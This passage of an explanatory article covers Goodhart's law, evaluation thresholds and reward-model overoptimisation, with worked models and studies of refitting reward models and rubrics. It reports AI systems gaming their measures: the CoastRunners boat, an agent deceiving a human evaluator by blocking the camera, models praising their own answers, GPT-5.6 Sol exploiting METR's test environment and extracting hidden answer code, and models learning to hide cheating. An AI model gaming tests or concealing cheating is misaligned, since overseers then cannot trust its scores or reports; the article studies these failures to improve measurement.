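# Revising Evaluation Targets and Reward Thresholds to Limit Goodhart's Law in AI Systems

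## Goodhart's law, thresholds and the ways to revise a measure

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes a worse guide to what people care about once they start rewarding increases in it. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Examples come from schools, hospitals, factories and banks, and also from artificial intelligence, where developers train systems by rewarding one score and then compare the finished systems by another. In all of these fields, the score tends to climb and then level off, and someone proposes a stricter or more lenient pass mark, or a new test. Some of these revisions bring the score back into line with its purpose, while others change the target without fixing the problem.

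The *true objective* is what the people who set a measure want, whether or not anyone can measure it. The *proxy* is the measurable score that stands in for it. A *threshold* (also cut-off or pass mark) is the value of the proxy at which a reward, grade, duty or restriction begins. *Goodhart drift* is the growing gap between the proxy and the true objective as optimisation of the proxy continues.

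*Beyond Targets*, a commentary on the gaming of New Zealand's waiting-time target for emergency departments, stresses the difference between a proxy and a threshold, which are easily confused. Hospitals have to time patients' stays to run an emergency department safely. The target adds an externally imposed six-hour limit, which is meant to prevent needlessly long waits, not to make every patient wait that long.

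### From monetary policy to a general law

Goodhart's law began as a remark about central banking. The British monetary authorities adopted a new approach to monetary management in 1971, and Goodhart (1975) reviewed the results in *Problems of monetary management*. The abstract to the 1984 reprint describes the experience as troublesome and at times unhappy. Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..."

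Steele (1999) explains in *What is Goodhart's Law?* that the regularities Goodhart had in mind are real, but depend heavily on the institutions in force when the data were collected. McIntyre (2000) cites a reference book's explanation that control breaks these regularities because financial institutions can easily invent new kinds of financial asset. If a central bank restrains one kind of money because it has moved with spending in the past, banks have a reason to supply something similar that the statistic leaves out.

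The most quoted version of the law came two decades later, from university administration. Hoskin (1996), in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’*, gave it as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing about the audit of British universities in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), phrased it more smoothly: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her version is broader than Goodhart's because it covers any score that someone has a reason to raise, while he described a correlation that fails when a government relies on it. Goodhart may not have been the first to have the idea. *Building less-flawed metrics* gives likely priority to the social scientist Donald Campbell, who saw that people exploit the metrics used to judge them.

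Taken literally, both statements are too strong. Unintended Consequences' *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart's Law)*, a blog essay, quotes a counterexample from the economics writer Noah Smith. Frequent hand-washing is correlated with fewer infectious diseases. Governments pressed food workers and schoolchildren to wash their hands, and the correlation held because washing removes germs. Paying people for each hand-washing they logged would presumably have worked less well, since they could log washes they never did. Whether a proxy stays useful under pressure depends on how it is connected to the true objective, and on how many ways there are to raise it without advancing that objective.

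### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts the failures by mechanism. In its basic set-up, a regulator cannot observe its goal G directly, so it relies on a metric M, chooses a cut-off c, and admits only the cases where M is at least c. The cut-off is a threshold in the sense above. Raising it puts more selection pressure on the metric, and this pressure causes Goodhart drift.

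The first mechanism, *regressional* Goodhart, arises from imperfect measurement alone. If the measure M equals the goal G plus random noise, cases with very high M tend to have both high G and lucky noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of intelligent agents, gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. If G and the noise follow bell curves of equal width, a candidate who scores ten points above average on M is, on average, only five points above average on G. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable with any inexact metric, though a reviser who knows the size of the noise can discount for it.

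The damage from Goodhart's law depends on how the metric's errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models a metric as the goal plus an error and finds only a weak effect when the errors are normally distributed. When extreme errors are much more common, following a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's own distribution, the metric and the goal become *negatively* correlated among the top scores. A stricter pass mark can then select worse candidates.

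*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes a system outside the range in which anyone checked the proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads low beyond its design limit, so the usual relation between measured wind and storm damage fails in the worst storms. The change can be abrupt, which makes it harder to foresee than the steady shortfall in regressional Goodhart.

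In *causal* Goodhart, the proxy is correlated with the goal but does not cause it, so increasing the proxy does not advance the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes an example from AI training. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model (a model trained on preferences to score another model's outputs) may learn to give longer answers higher scores. Training a model to maximize those scores then produces longer answers that are no better.

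*Adversarial* Goodhart involves a second party with aims of its own. The standard example is the bounty on dead cobras that the British supposedly offered in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* excluded this mechanism, arguing that the language models in its experiments were too weak to manipulate their scorer. It warned that its results might break down once models could do so, which they could by 2026.

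### Specification gaming, from a racing boat to a time horizon

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. When the measure is a training reward, researchers usually call this reward hacking.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case, an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward). The game awards points for hitting targets along the route but doesn't directly reward progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would be a good enough measure of racing. The trained agent instead circled in an isolated lagoon, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed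 other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

No pass mark would have helped. The burning boat would pass a mark set at the human average, and it would be more likely to pass a higher one than a person who finishes the race.

Krakovna and colleagues note that a strong learning algorithm may quickly find a loophole in a slightly wrong specification that a weak one might never find. So a measure that worked for years can fail without being changed, because the system it measures became more capable.

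The evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, shows how serious this problem had become by June 2026. METR (2026), an independent organisation that tests AI systems, tried to measure the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half of the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR calculates this figure from a model's results on coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

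METR detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any public model it had tested with the same software. Cheating here means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model included exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden test suite. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

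METR then had to decide how to score runs in which the model succeeded by cheating. Its standard rule counts them as failures, which gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes raises the estimate to more than 270 hours. Excluding them gives 71 hours, but it also leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the interval runs from 13 to 11,400 hours. The model's behaviour is the same in all three calculations, so the scoring rule alone changes the estimate by a factor of more than twenty.

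METR does not regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model's abilities in software and research were not far beyond the best existing systems, because it looked beyond its own proxy to other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and to the long-run trend. Two caveats apply to the evidence. METR believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions also affects how often a model cheats, so the rate only partly reflects the model itself. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve the post under a non-disclosure agreement, although METR reports that it changed no conclusions because of the review.

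### Why a score stops rising

People often decide to revise a measure when they see a *plateau*, a period in which the score, or the gap between the best systems' scores, has stopped changing noticeably. A plateau can mean at least three things, which require different responses.

When everyone who takes a test has mastered the task it measures, the scores are still accurate but no longer distinguish between test-takers. Strathern noticed a version of this in examinations. In the passage that Unintended Consequences reproduces, she remarks that the more people come to expect a good result, the less the result separates one candidate from another.

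The measure may be exhausted, so that it no longer shows when the underlying ability grows or differs between systems. For AI benchmarks this is usually called saturation, the state in which the top systems score near the ceiling and nobody can tell them apart statistically. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studies it systematically. METR's suite was close to saturation before GPT-5.6 Sol arrived. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of its 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more, which makes any estimate in that range unstable. The trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol therefore came both from the model's cheating and from a suite that was already nearly saturated.

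The learner may also be stuck. Its performance could still improve a lot, and the test would register the improvement, but the current method of learning or working has reached its limit. For example, a boat that has settled into circling a lagoon is unlikely to find the finish line by training longer on the same reward.

The score alone doesn't show which of these has happened. Testing on new items of the same difficulty helps a little. If results fall sharply, the old items had probably leaked or the systems had learned their quirks. Harder items help more, because scores will spread out again if the old measure could no longer distinguish between systems, while a stuck learner will do badly. To establish mastery, someone has to check the true objective directly, for example by having experts inspect a sample of the work. That is slow and expensive, and the expense is usually why a proxy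 was used.

Gaming also makes scores harder to interpret. Systems can score near the ceiling either by mastering the task or by exploiting flaws in the test, and the score alone doesn't show which. Similarly, when scores start rising again after a long plateau, the systems may only have become better at gaming the test.

### Five ways to respond

The simplest response is to raise the threshold, which suits a mastered task where further improvement still has some value. This leaves all the proxy's faults in place, and according to Manheim and Garrabrant, the extra selection pressure makes them worse. Resetting a threshold up or down based on recent performance is called *re-baselining*. When the people being measured expect it, they hold back because a good result will raise their next target, a problem known as the ratchet effect.

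Lowering the threshold makes sense when a learner is stuck and cannot reach the pass mark honestly. It reduces pressure on the proxy and removes some of the incentive to game it. But it also excuses people who could have done better, and a critic who sees only the new threshold cannot tell whether the old one was mistaken or the evaluators simply gave up on it.

A third option is to replace the test items and keep the scoring rule. This is the natural remedy for leaked questions, and harder items also help when systems already score near the maximum. New items do not fix a fault in the scoring rule. A new CoastRunners course with reappearing targets, for example, would still reward an agent for circling to hit them repeatedly.

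*Refitting* the proxy means changing how the score is computed, using new evidence about the true objective. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot arm whose designers wanted it to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's bottom face. The arm flipped the red brick upside down instead of stacking it. If the two bricks are about equally tall, the bottom face ends up at about the same height either way, so no cut-off on height can separate flipping from stacking. The specification must also require that the red brick's top face is above its bottom face and that the bottom face lines up with the top of the blue brick.

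The extra conditions come from watching the arm fail, as is typical of refitting, and it is easy to miss one. Asking people to judge the result avoids having to list every condition, but the agent can then exploit mistakes in their judgment. In another experiment that Krakovna and colleagues report, an agent that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that the human evaluator believed it had succeeded. More feedback can correct a learned score of this kind if someone notices the trick.

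The last response is to stop optimising the proxy but keep measuring it. Manheim and Garrabrant give the reason in their discussion of causal failures, where extreme interventions can achieve less than moderate ones and further selection can do harm. *Embedded Agency* makes a similar point about extremal failures, which typical outputs avoid, because optimising hard leads away from typical outputs. Stopping forgoes any real improvement still to come. It is also the hardest option for competitors, since any one that stops alone falls behind the others.

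### A small model of effort and gaming

A toy calculation, with numbers not drawn from data, shows why it matters which of these a reviser chooses. The most similar published model is probably in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018), where an evaluator chooses a decision rule and an agent then divides its effort between self-improvement and gaming. The toy calculation's assumption about costs also has a precedent. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) works out a case in which manipulation has quadratic costs.

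Suppose that an optimiser (a student, a hospital, a training algorithm) must reach a threshold and wants to do so as cheaply as possible. It can do real work, in the amount e, or game the measure, in the amount g:

Score = e + g

Cost = e²/2 + g²/(2k), with k = 0.25

Real work cannot exceed 80. Because of the squared terms, each further unit of real work or gaming costs more than the one before. With k at 0.25, the marginal cost is e for real work and 4g for gaming, so it rises four times as fast for gaming. But the first unit of gaming costs almost nothing, so even a mostly honest optimiser does some. The lowest-cost mix makes the two marginal costs equal, which gives e = 4g as long as the limit on real work allows.

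With a threshold of 100, the answer is e = 80 and g = 20, which just reaches the limit. The score overstates real work by 20 points.

The reviser notices that everyone passes and raises the threshold to 110. Real work is already at its maximum of 80 units, so the whole ten-point increase in the score comes from gaming, which rises to g = 30. Without that maximum, the optimiser would supply 88 units of real work and 22 of gaming.

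Suppose the reviser instead repairs the measure so that gaming earns half credit, and leaves the threshold at 100. The score is now e + g/2. Real work still supplies 80 points, so the other 20 must come from gaming, which now takes 40 units. The repair improves the proxy but doubles the gaming. The published score is 100 before and after the repair, so the score alone doesn't show either change.

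If the reviser also resets the threshold to 85 when making the repair, then e = 80 and g = 10. Real work is at its maximum, gaming is half its starting level, and the score overstates real work by only 5 points.

| Credit for gaming | Threshold | Real work e | Gaming g | Score minus real work | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 100 | 80 | 20 | 20 | 4,000 |
| Full | 110 | 80 | 30 | 30 | 5,000 |
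| Full | 90 | 72 | 18 | 18 | 3,240 |
| Half | 100 | 80 | 40 | 20 | 6,400 |
| Half | 85 | 80 | 10 | 5 | 3,400 |

In the row for a threshold of 90, lowering the threshold without a repair reduces gaming by 2 and real work by 8, because the optimiser cuts both in proportion. This is a poor result if the goal is real work.

The figure of 85 depends on c, the share of credit that gaming earns. The optimiser can meet a threshold of up to 80 × (1 + kc²) before the limit on real work forces extra gaming. This maximum is 100 at full credit and 85 at half credit. A refit changes c, and so changes the right threshold. A reviser who changes the proxy but keeps the old pass mark for continuity has, in effect, tightened it.

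The model leaves out at least three things that matter in practice.

The calculation assumed that the optimiser always passes, whatever the cost, but it may prefer to fail. If passing is worth 4,500 to it, it will meet a threshold of 100 at a cost of 4,000. At a threshold of 110 the cost is 5,000, so it gives up and real work drops from 80 to nothing. If passing is worth 6,000, it meets the threshold of 110 but gives up if the measure is repaired and the threshold isn't reset. In real populations, people's distances from the threshold vary. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) finds that agents close to the threshold choose manipulation, which has a low cost but may not work, over improvement, which has a high cost but is certain to work. Agents further away choose to improve when the cost of improvement is low enough. Moving a threshold therefore also changes who has a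 reason to cheat.

The limit on real work may also move. If better teaching or a better training method raises it from 80 to 88, the threshold of 110 produces 88 units of real work and 22 of gaming, so a threshold that is too high today may be reasonable next year. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026) studies a series of tests taken by agents whose true quality can change. It designs the sequence to encourage improvement, and in its simulations an agent that never games does best among the mixed strategies compared. This is encouraging, but the result applies to well-designed sequences, and most real thresholds were set less carefully.

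The model's hardest omission to repair seems to be that the reviser may not know how much of the score reflects real work. A score of 110 looks the same whether it contains 80 units of real work or 88. To arrive at 85, the reviser in the model needed to know the limit on real work, the cost of gaming and the credit that gaming still earned after the repair. An actual reviser sees none of these directly. *Strategic Evaluation* (2023) adds that what the evaluator is trying to measure may itself differ from what society wanted when it asked for a test.

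The line between work and gaming is not always sharp. Krakovna and colleagues place the flipped Lego brick on the same spectrum as the 37th move that the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol, which surprised human experts and proved pivotal. They say there is no objective way to distinguish the two kinds of surprise. METR had advantages that most people revising a measure lack, including a written definition of cheating and access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw chain of thought (the reasoning the model writes out before it answers), but its estimates still ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270.

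## Refitting the reward model between rounds of training

Refitting is easiest to study in language model training, because researchers can build a proxy, optimise a model against it, rebuild the proxy from new evidence and measure how each step affected the true objective. The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's choices between pairs of answers as a proxy for answer quality.

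### From preference pairs to a trained model

Developers usually start with a language model fine-tuned on example answers. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) divides the training that follows into three steps: collecting preferences, training a reward model and optimising the language model against it.

To collect preferences, developers have the model write two answers to each prompt, and a person marks the better one. The data record which answer the person preferred, but not by how much.

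The reward model is typically another language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Developers assume that its scores R predict people's choices through the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

If two answers have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of winning. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. Only differences between scores matter, so adding ten points to every answer would leave the probabilities unchanged. Developers who refit a reward model therefore have no pass mark to reset, unlike the reviser in the toy calculation above.

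In the last step, the language model (now called the policy) writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The policy usually maximises this quantity:

R(answer) − λ × log(probability of the answer now / probability at the start)

The second term is the KL penalty. Its average over the policy's answers is λ times the KL divergence, which measures in nats how far the policy's output distribution has moved from its starting point. Developers include the penalty because the reward model was trained on the starting model's answers and may misjudge very different ones. The penalty's strength varies a lot. Wolf and colleagues set λ to 0.0001, so a policy that has moved 200 nats loses only 0.02 points on average.

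### A curve with a peak

The standard account of what happens next comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, because asking people to judge answers at every stage of optimisation would have cost too much. This model's score is called the *gold reward*. The model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, as proxies. They then optimised against the proxies and measured how the gold reward changed.

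The simplest way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The KL divergence is then log n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the results followed a simple curve:

gold reward = d(α − βd)

The coefficient α sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce the gain. The gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). The table shows two invented cases, both with α = 1.

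| Distance d | Gold reward, β = 0.1 | Gold reward, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 (peak) | 3.75 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 (peak) |
| 15 | −7.5 | 3.75 |
| 20 | −20 | 0 |

Halving β moves the peak from d = 5 to d = 10 and doubles its height. At d = 10, a developer with the worse proxy has lost the whole gain, while one with the better proxy has just reached the maximum. But a peak remains as long as β is above zero, and optimising past it does harm.

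These distances are only illustrative. Gao and colleagues tested best-of-n up to 60,000 answers per prompt, which is about 10 nats, or d ≈ 3.2. Reaching d = 5 would take about 200 billion answers per prompt. They proposed the curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000 well.

For reinforcement learning, they found a slightly different curve, d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same shape in methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard, the curve fitted these methods, although a quadratic in d fitted about as well. The paper also tested a correction for length bias, a known fault of learned preferences. The correction did not reduce overoptimisation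 and may have made it worse, so repairing one known fault is not always enough.

### How much more data helps

In the 2022 experiments, larger proxy reward models and more preference data both reduced overoptimization, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how α and β depend on the amount of data.

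Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose a rule for the gain itself. They treat training as choosing among answers whose true quality follows a bell curve, guided only by a set of M comparisons. If K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, the largest possible gain over the starting model grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

Each term reflects a separate limit. Keeping a policy within K nats of its starting point limits how selective it can be. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so the developer has no information about the quality of any others and cannot expect to do better than the best of those 2M. Letting K grow much faster than log M risks overoptimisation.

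To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold scorer and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and varied M from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy with noise-free labels, √log M accounted for 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, while a straight line in M accounted for 57.1%. Plain log M accounted for 99.0%, and it fit slightly better than √log M when the smallest proxy had noisy labels. The exact form is therefore less certain than the finding that returns diminish quickly. Increasing M from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M but raises √log M by only 41%.

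This rule covers comparisons that developers choose before they know which answers are good. When they refit the reward model between rounds, however, the new comparisons come from a policy that has already learned to score well. Aouad and colleagues leave that case to future work.

### What refitting should add, in theory

Gao and colleagues did estimate the benefit of refitting, under simplifying assumptions. Suppose that a developer splits a reinforcement learning run of total distance d into k equal stages and trains a new reward model before each. If α and β are the same in every stage and the distances simply add up, each stage contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)). Together, the k stages give

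gold reward = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The refits therefore add βd log k, or about 1.39βd for four stages. The gain arises because each stage covers only the early, steep part of its curve, before the proxy's errors flatten it. Under these assumptions, k stages also move the peak k times further out and make it k times higher.

Refitting does not change α in the formula, so it does not reduce the part of the loss that comes from ordinary noise in the proxy (regressional Goodhart). Gao and colleagues also expected the formula to fail once the stages became too short, and they called for experiments with several rounds.

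### Four rounds in a simulation

Wolf and colleagues ran such an experiment on AlpacaFarm, a dataset of instructions for simulating training from human feedback. Their policy had 410 million parameters and their gold scorer 7 billion. In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions and the gold scorer chose between them. The researchers then trained a new proxy, usually with 70 million parameters, and optimised the policy against it for 6,000 steps. Every 300 steps, they compared the proxy's scores with the gold scores on 2,000 held-out instructions.

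They repeated this for four rounds. Most configurations had eight runs with different random seeds, while one had only four because computing time ran short.

After one round, the gold reward collapsed and turned negative once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats from its starting point. After four rounds, with the policy restarted from the same base model each time, it stayed positive even at large distances for every tested method of combining the preference data. Pooling the data from every round worked best, most clearly between 50 and 200 nats, and was already ahead in the second round. Sampling from each round to keep the training set at a constant size did slightly better than using only the newest data, but worse than pooling.

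In the newest-data version, the fourth reward model had no more comparisons than the first, yet it held up much better under optimisation. The source of the comparisons must therefore matter, as well as their number. A reward model fitted to comparisons of a trained policy's answers can correct errors that the original model's answers never exposed. This version had only four runs, so the size of the effect is less certain.

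Wolf and colleagues tried to get the same benefit by combining the reward models instead of the data. They averaged the models' scores, averaged their weights, or took the lowest score any model gave. When the reward models had 70 million parameters, averaging the scores or the weights was not clearly better than using the newest model alone. At 160 million parameters, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both improved results substantially and came close to matching pooled data by the fourth round.

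The gains shrank after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four, whatever the design. The square-root rule partly explains this. If pooling increases a developer's comparisons from 1,000 to 4,000, √log M rises by about 10%, and roughly half of that rise comes from the second round. This estimate is rough because the rule assumes the data are chosen in advance.

These experiments used a policy and proxies that were tiny by 2026 standards, and 1,000 comparisons per round, fewer than Gao and colleagues' reward models needed to begin learning much. If a similar minimum applies here, pooling may help partly by providing enough data to pass it, and a developer who starts with plenty of data would gain less. The gold scorer also gave consistent labels, which human judges do not. A developer can more safely rely on the ranking of the methods than on the number of useful rounds.

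### Restarting the policy or continuing it

After refitting the reward model, a developer must also choose which policy to train against it. Continuing from the latest policy keeps the progress from earlier training, along with any bad behavior the policy learned under the old proxy, while restarting from the base model discards both.

In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, restarting the policy each round was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimised again in the second round, and their average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth. Policies that started afresh, with preference data sampled in the same way, improved in every round, so the reward models' training data alone did not explain the difference. The continuing policies' answers had also become less varied after long optimisation, and reinforcement learning needs varied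 answers to find better ones.

As a compromise, Wolf and colleagues tried starting each round from a policy partway between the previous round's starting point and its final result. Average results improved steadily, and larger reward models helped considerably, but the method could not recover the runs that had overoptimised most. They suspect that with more rounds it might match restarting.

The 2022 formula assumes that the policy continues from one stage to the next, but also that stages are short, so the failure of continued training does not refute it. Wolf and colleagues trained for the full 6,000 steps in every round, which took some policies well past their peak before the next refit. A developer who stopped each round earlier might continue safely, but would need a way to tell where the peak was.

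Restarting also has a drawback, because each new policy has to relearn everything in a single run and benefits from earlier rounds only through the better reward model. Wolf and colleagues note that this limits how much each policy can gain.

### Rewriting the scoring rubric

A reward model's faults are hard to find because they lie in millions or billions of learned parameters. In 2025, several groups used a proxy that people can read, a *rubric* that lists weighted criteria for each prompt. A language model judges whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. A developer can refit this proxy by adding or rewording a criterion.

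Rubrics leave out a lot, however. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, give the example of a chemistry question about testing for carbon dioxide. The rubric rewards any answer that mentions limewater turning milky, so an answer padded with irrelevant facts gets the same full score as a concise one. They also cite earlier work in which models learned to praise their own answers. Claiming that the advice was highly relevant often led the grader to rate it that way.

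#### Refining rubrics before training

In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) analyze which of a rubric's errors do the most damage. They assume that the true quality of the starting model's answers is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that the proxy's scores have the same spread but may rank the answers differently. Optimal training then multiplies the probability of an answer with proxy score u by a factor proportional to exp(u/λ), where λ is the strength of the KL penalty. With λ = 0.1, the factor for an answer scoring 1 is about 148 times the factor for one scoring 0.5. Errors among the top-scoring answers therefore matter far more than errors among mediocre ones. In their calculations, a proxy that ranked only the best 10% of answers correctly came close to the ideal result once the policy had moved a moderate distance from the starting model.

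Their refitting method therefore starts with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, writing a rubric for each prompt. Stronger models then supply candidate answers, which are scored against the current rubric. GPT-4.1 compares the top two and adds or refines criteria that tell them apart, and the cycle repeats. In one medical case, two excellent answers tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion requiring mention of urgent imaging.

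Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base, an 8-billion-parameter base model, with rubrics at different stages of refinement. The table shows its win rates against Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model, as judged by GPT-4.1. "Good" and "great" refer to the model that supplied the answers for comparison. The last column shows how often the rubrics matched GPT-4.1's preference between two strong answers.

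| Rubric | General prompts | Health | Finance | Agreement on strong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the prompt alone | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% | 40.3% |
| One good pair | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% | 42.2% |
| One great pair | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% | 45.8% |
| Four great pairs | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% | 49.2% |
| Four great, diverse pairs | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% | 47.9% |

Win rates rise with every refinement, though agreement on strong answers falls slightly in the last row. Agreement stays below half partly because Zhang and colleagues counted ties as errors. On general prompts, rubrics beat fine-tuning only after refinement. Fine-tuning the base model on the great model's answers gave a win rate of 35.9%, higher than the unrefined rubric's.

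GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results, so some of the improvement could reflect its biases. The score also rose from 0.300 to 0.351 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark that provides a more independent check because human experts wrote its rubrics.

In longer training runs on health and finance, models trained on the initial rubrics, or on rubrics refined with one pair, peaked early and then declined quickly. Models trained on the most refined rubrics declined only late in training.

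#### Adding criteria during training

Rezaei and colleagues revise the rubric during training. At each step, the current policy writes eight answers to a prompt, and a control model, either the original model or the policy from the previous step, writes eight more. Another language model, o3-mini, compares the answers in pairs and looks for differences that the rubric does not cover. It turns these into new criteria and merges duplicates, typically leaving about eight. The developers add them to the human-written rubric before computing the reward.

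The revised rubric can be harder for the policy without lowering its overall reward. The training algorithm compares each answer's score with the average for other answers to the same prompt, so a criterion that every answer fails has no effect on what the policy learns.

A short proof supports the approach. If the true objective is a weighted sum of criteria, the error in the direction of each training update is at most proportional to the total weight of the missing criteria, so adding a genuine criterion lowers this limit. But the proof assumes that the grader applies every criterion correctly, and it does not rule out errors from adding a criterion that does not belong.

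The experiments used Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. On AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model judges answers to everyday instructions, training with fixed human-written rubrics gave a win rate of 46.4%. Adding criteria during training raised the win rate to 55.0% with the previous step's policy as the control and to 54.0% with the original model as the control. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, accuracy rose from 36.2% to 38.1% with the previous policy as the control. On the held-out general prompts, which Rezaei and colleagues scored only with human-written criteria, the score rose from 61.0 to 63.2.

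Much of the AlpacaEval gain seems to come from longer answers. The untrained model won 30.0% of comparisons, or 28.2% after a correction for length. Fixed rubrics raised the uncorrected win rate by more than 16 points but left the corrected rate almost unchanged, at 28.0%. Evolving rubrics raised the corrected rate to 30.4% or 31.5%, depending on the control, a gain of two or three points compared with twenty-five before the correction.

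*DR Tulu* (2025) applies the idea to longer tasks, using evolving rubrics to train a research assistant that searches the web and has to support its claims with the evidence it finds.

### Does refitting only postpone exploitation?

Even if all of these results hold, refitting may only postpone the problem. Each new proxy has its own faults, and a policy trained for long enough may learn to exploit them. Wolf and colleagues raise this possibility themselves.

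In the experiments, the best gold reward at a given distance from the starting model improved with each round, and the gap between the average proxy score and the average gold score narrowed. On this evidence, refitting restored part of the link between the proxy and the true objective. Mere delay would have moved the peak in gold reward further out without raising it. Because the peak is higher, a developer who stops at the right moment gets a better model, as in the worked example where halving β doubles the height of the peak.

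Refitting the reward model does not prevent overoptimisation if optimisation continues without limit. Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, because averages can hide errors among the highest-scoring answers. In every round, the distributions diverged again once the policy had moved far from its starting point, though they did so fastest in the first round. Zhang and colleagues' refined rubrics also delayed the decline in performance but did not prevent it.

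Repeated refitting is also not guaranteed to settle down. Ideally, the developer would reach a reward model that stays the same when refitted to the answers of a policy trained on it. Repeated retraining is known to converge on such a model if, among other conditions, a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's behaviour. Wolf and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning generally violates this condition, since a slight change in rewards can make a very different strategy optimal.

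The developer controls every part of this process, including who labels the answers, when to refit and whether to restart, so revision is much easier than in a hospital or a factory. The policies in these experiments did not underperform in one round to get an easier reward model in the next, so there was no ratchet effect. With rubrics, however, developers hand part of the revision to another language model, and any kind of error that both it and the grader miss will remain after the refit.

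The most favourable assumption in the simulations is that the judge is always right. A gold scorer defines the true objective, so its labels on the new answers cannot be mistaken. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that human labels can differ from what people want, and that their experiments leave out this source of error. If an answer fools the people who label it, collecting more labels will teach the next reward model to prefer it. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI also found in 2025 that penalising a model for visible signs of cheating can teach it to hide them while continuing to cheat. The proxy and the labels may then agree more closely after each refit, even as both move further from the true objective.

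## Pass marks and reward caps in reinforcement learning

Developers can avoid fallible human labels when a program can check whether a maths answer matches the reference answer or whether code passes its tests. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, describes a training system that rewards correct final answers and uses no reward model, because reward models are prone to reward hacking. The checker is still a proxy, since wrong code can pass its tests. But it has a pass mark, and developers can give the policy harder problems once it passes most of the current ones. Where the reward is a continuous score, developers can cap the reward by giving no further credit above a certain point.

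### Why learning stalls near the ceiling

Many of these systems use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which judges each attempt against other attempts at the same problem. The policy writes a group of answers, the checker marks them, and the algorithm gives each answer an *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. If seven of eight attempts pass, each passing answer has an advantage of 0.38 and the failing one has −2.65. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the problem.

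The table shows how often this occurs if the attempts are independent.

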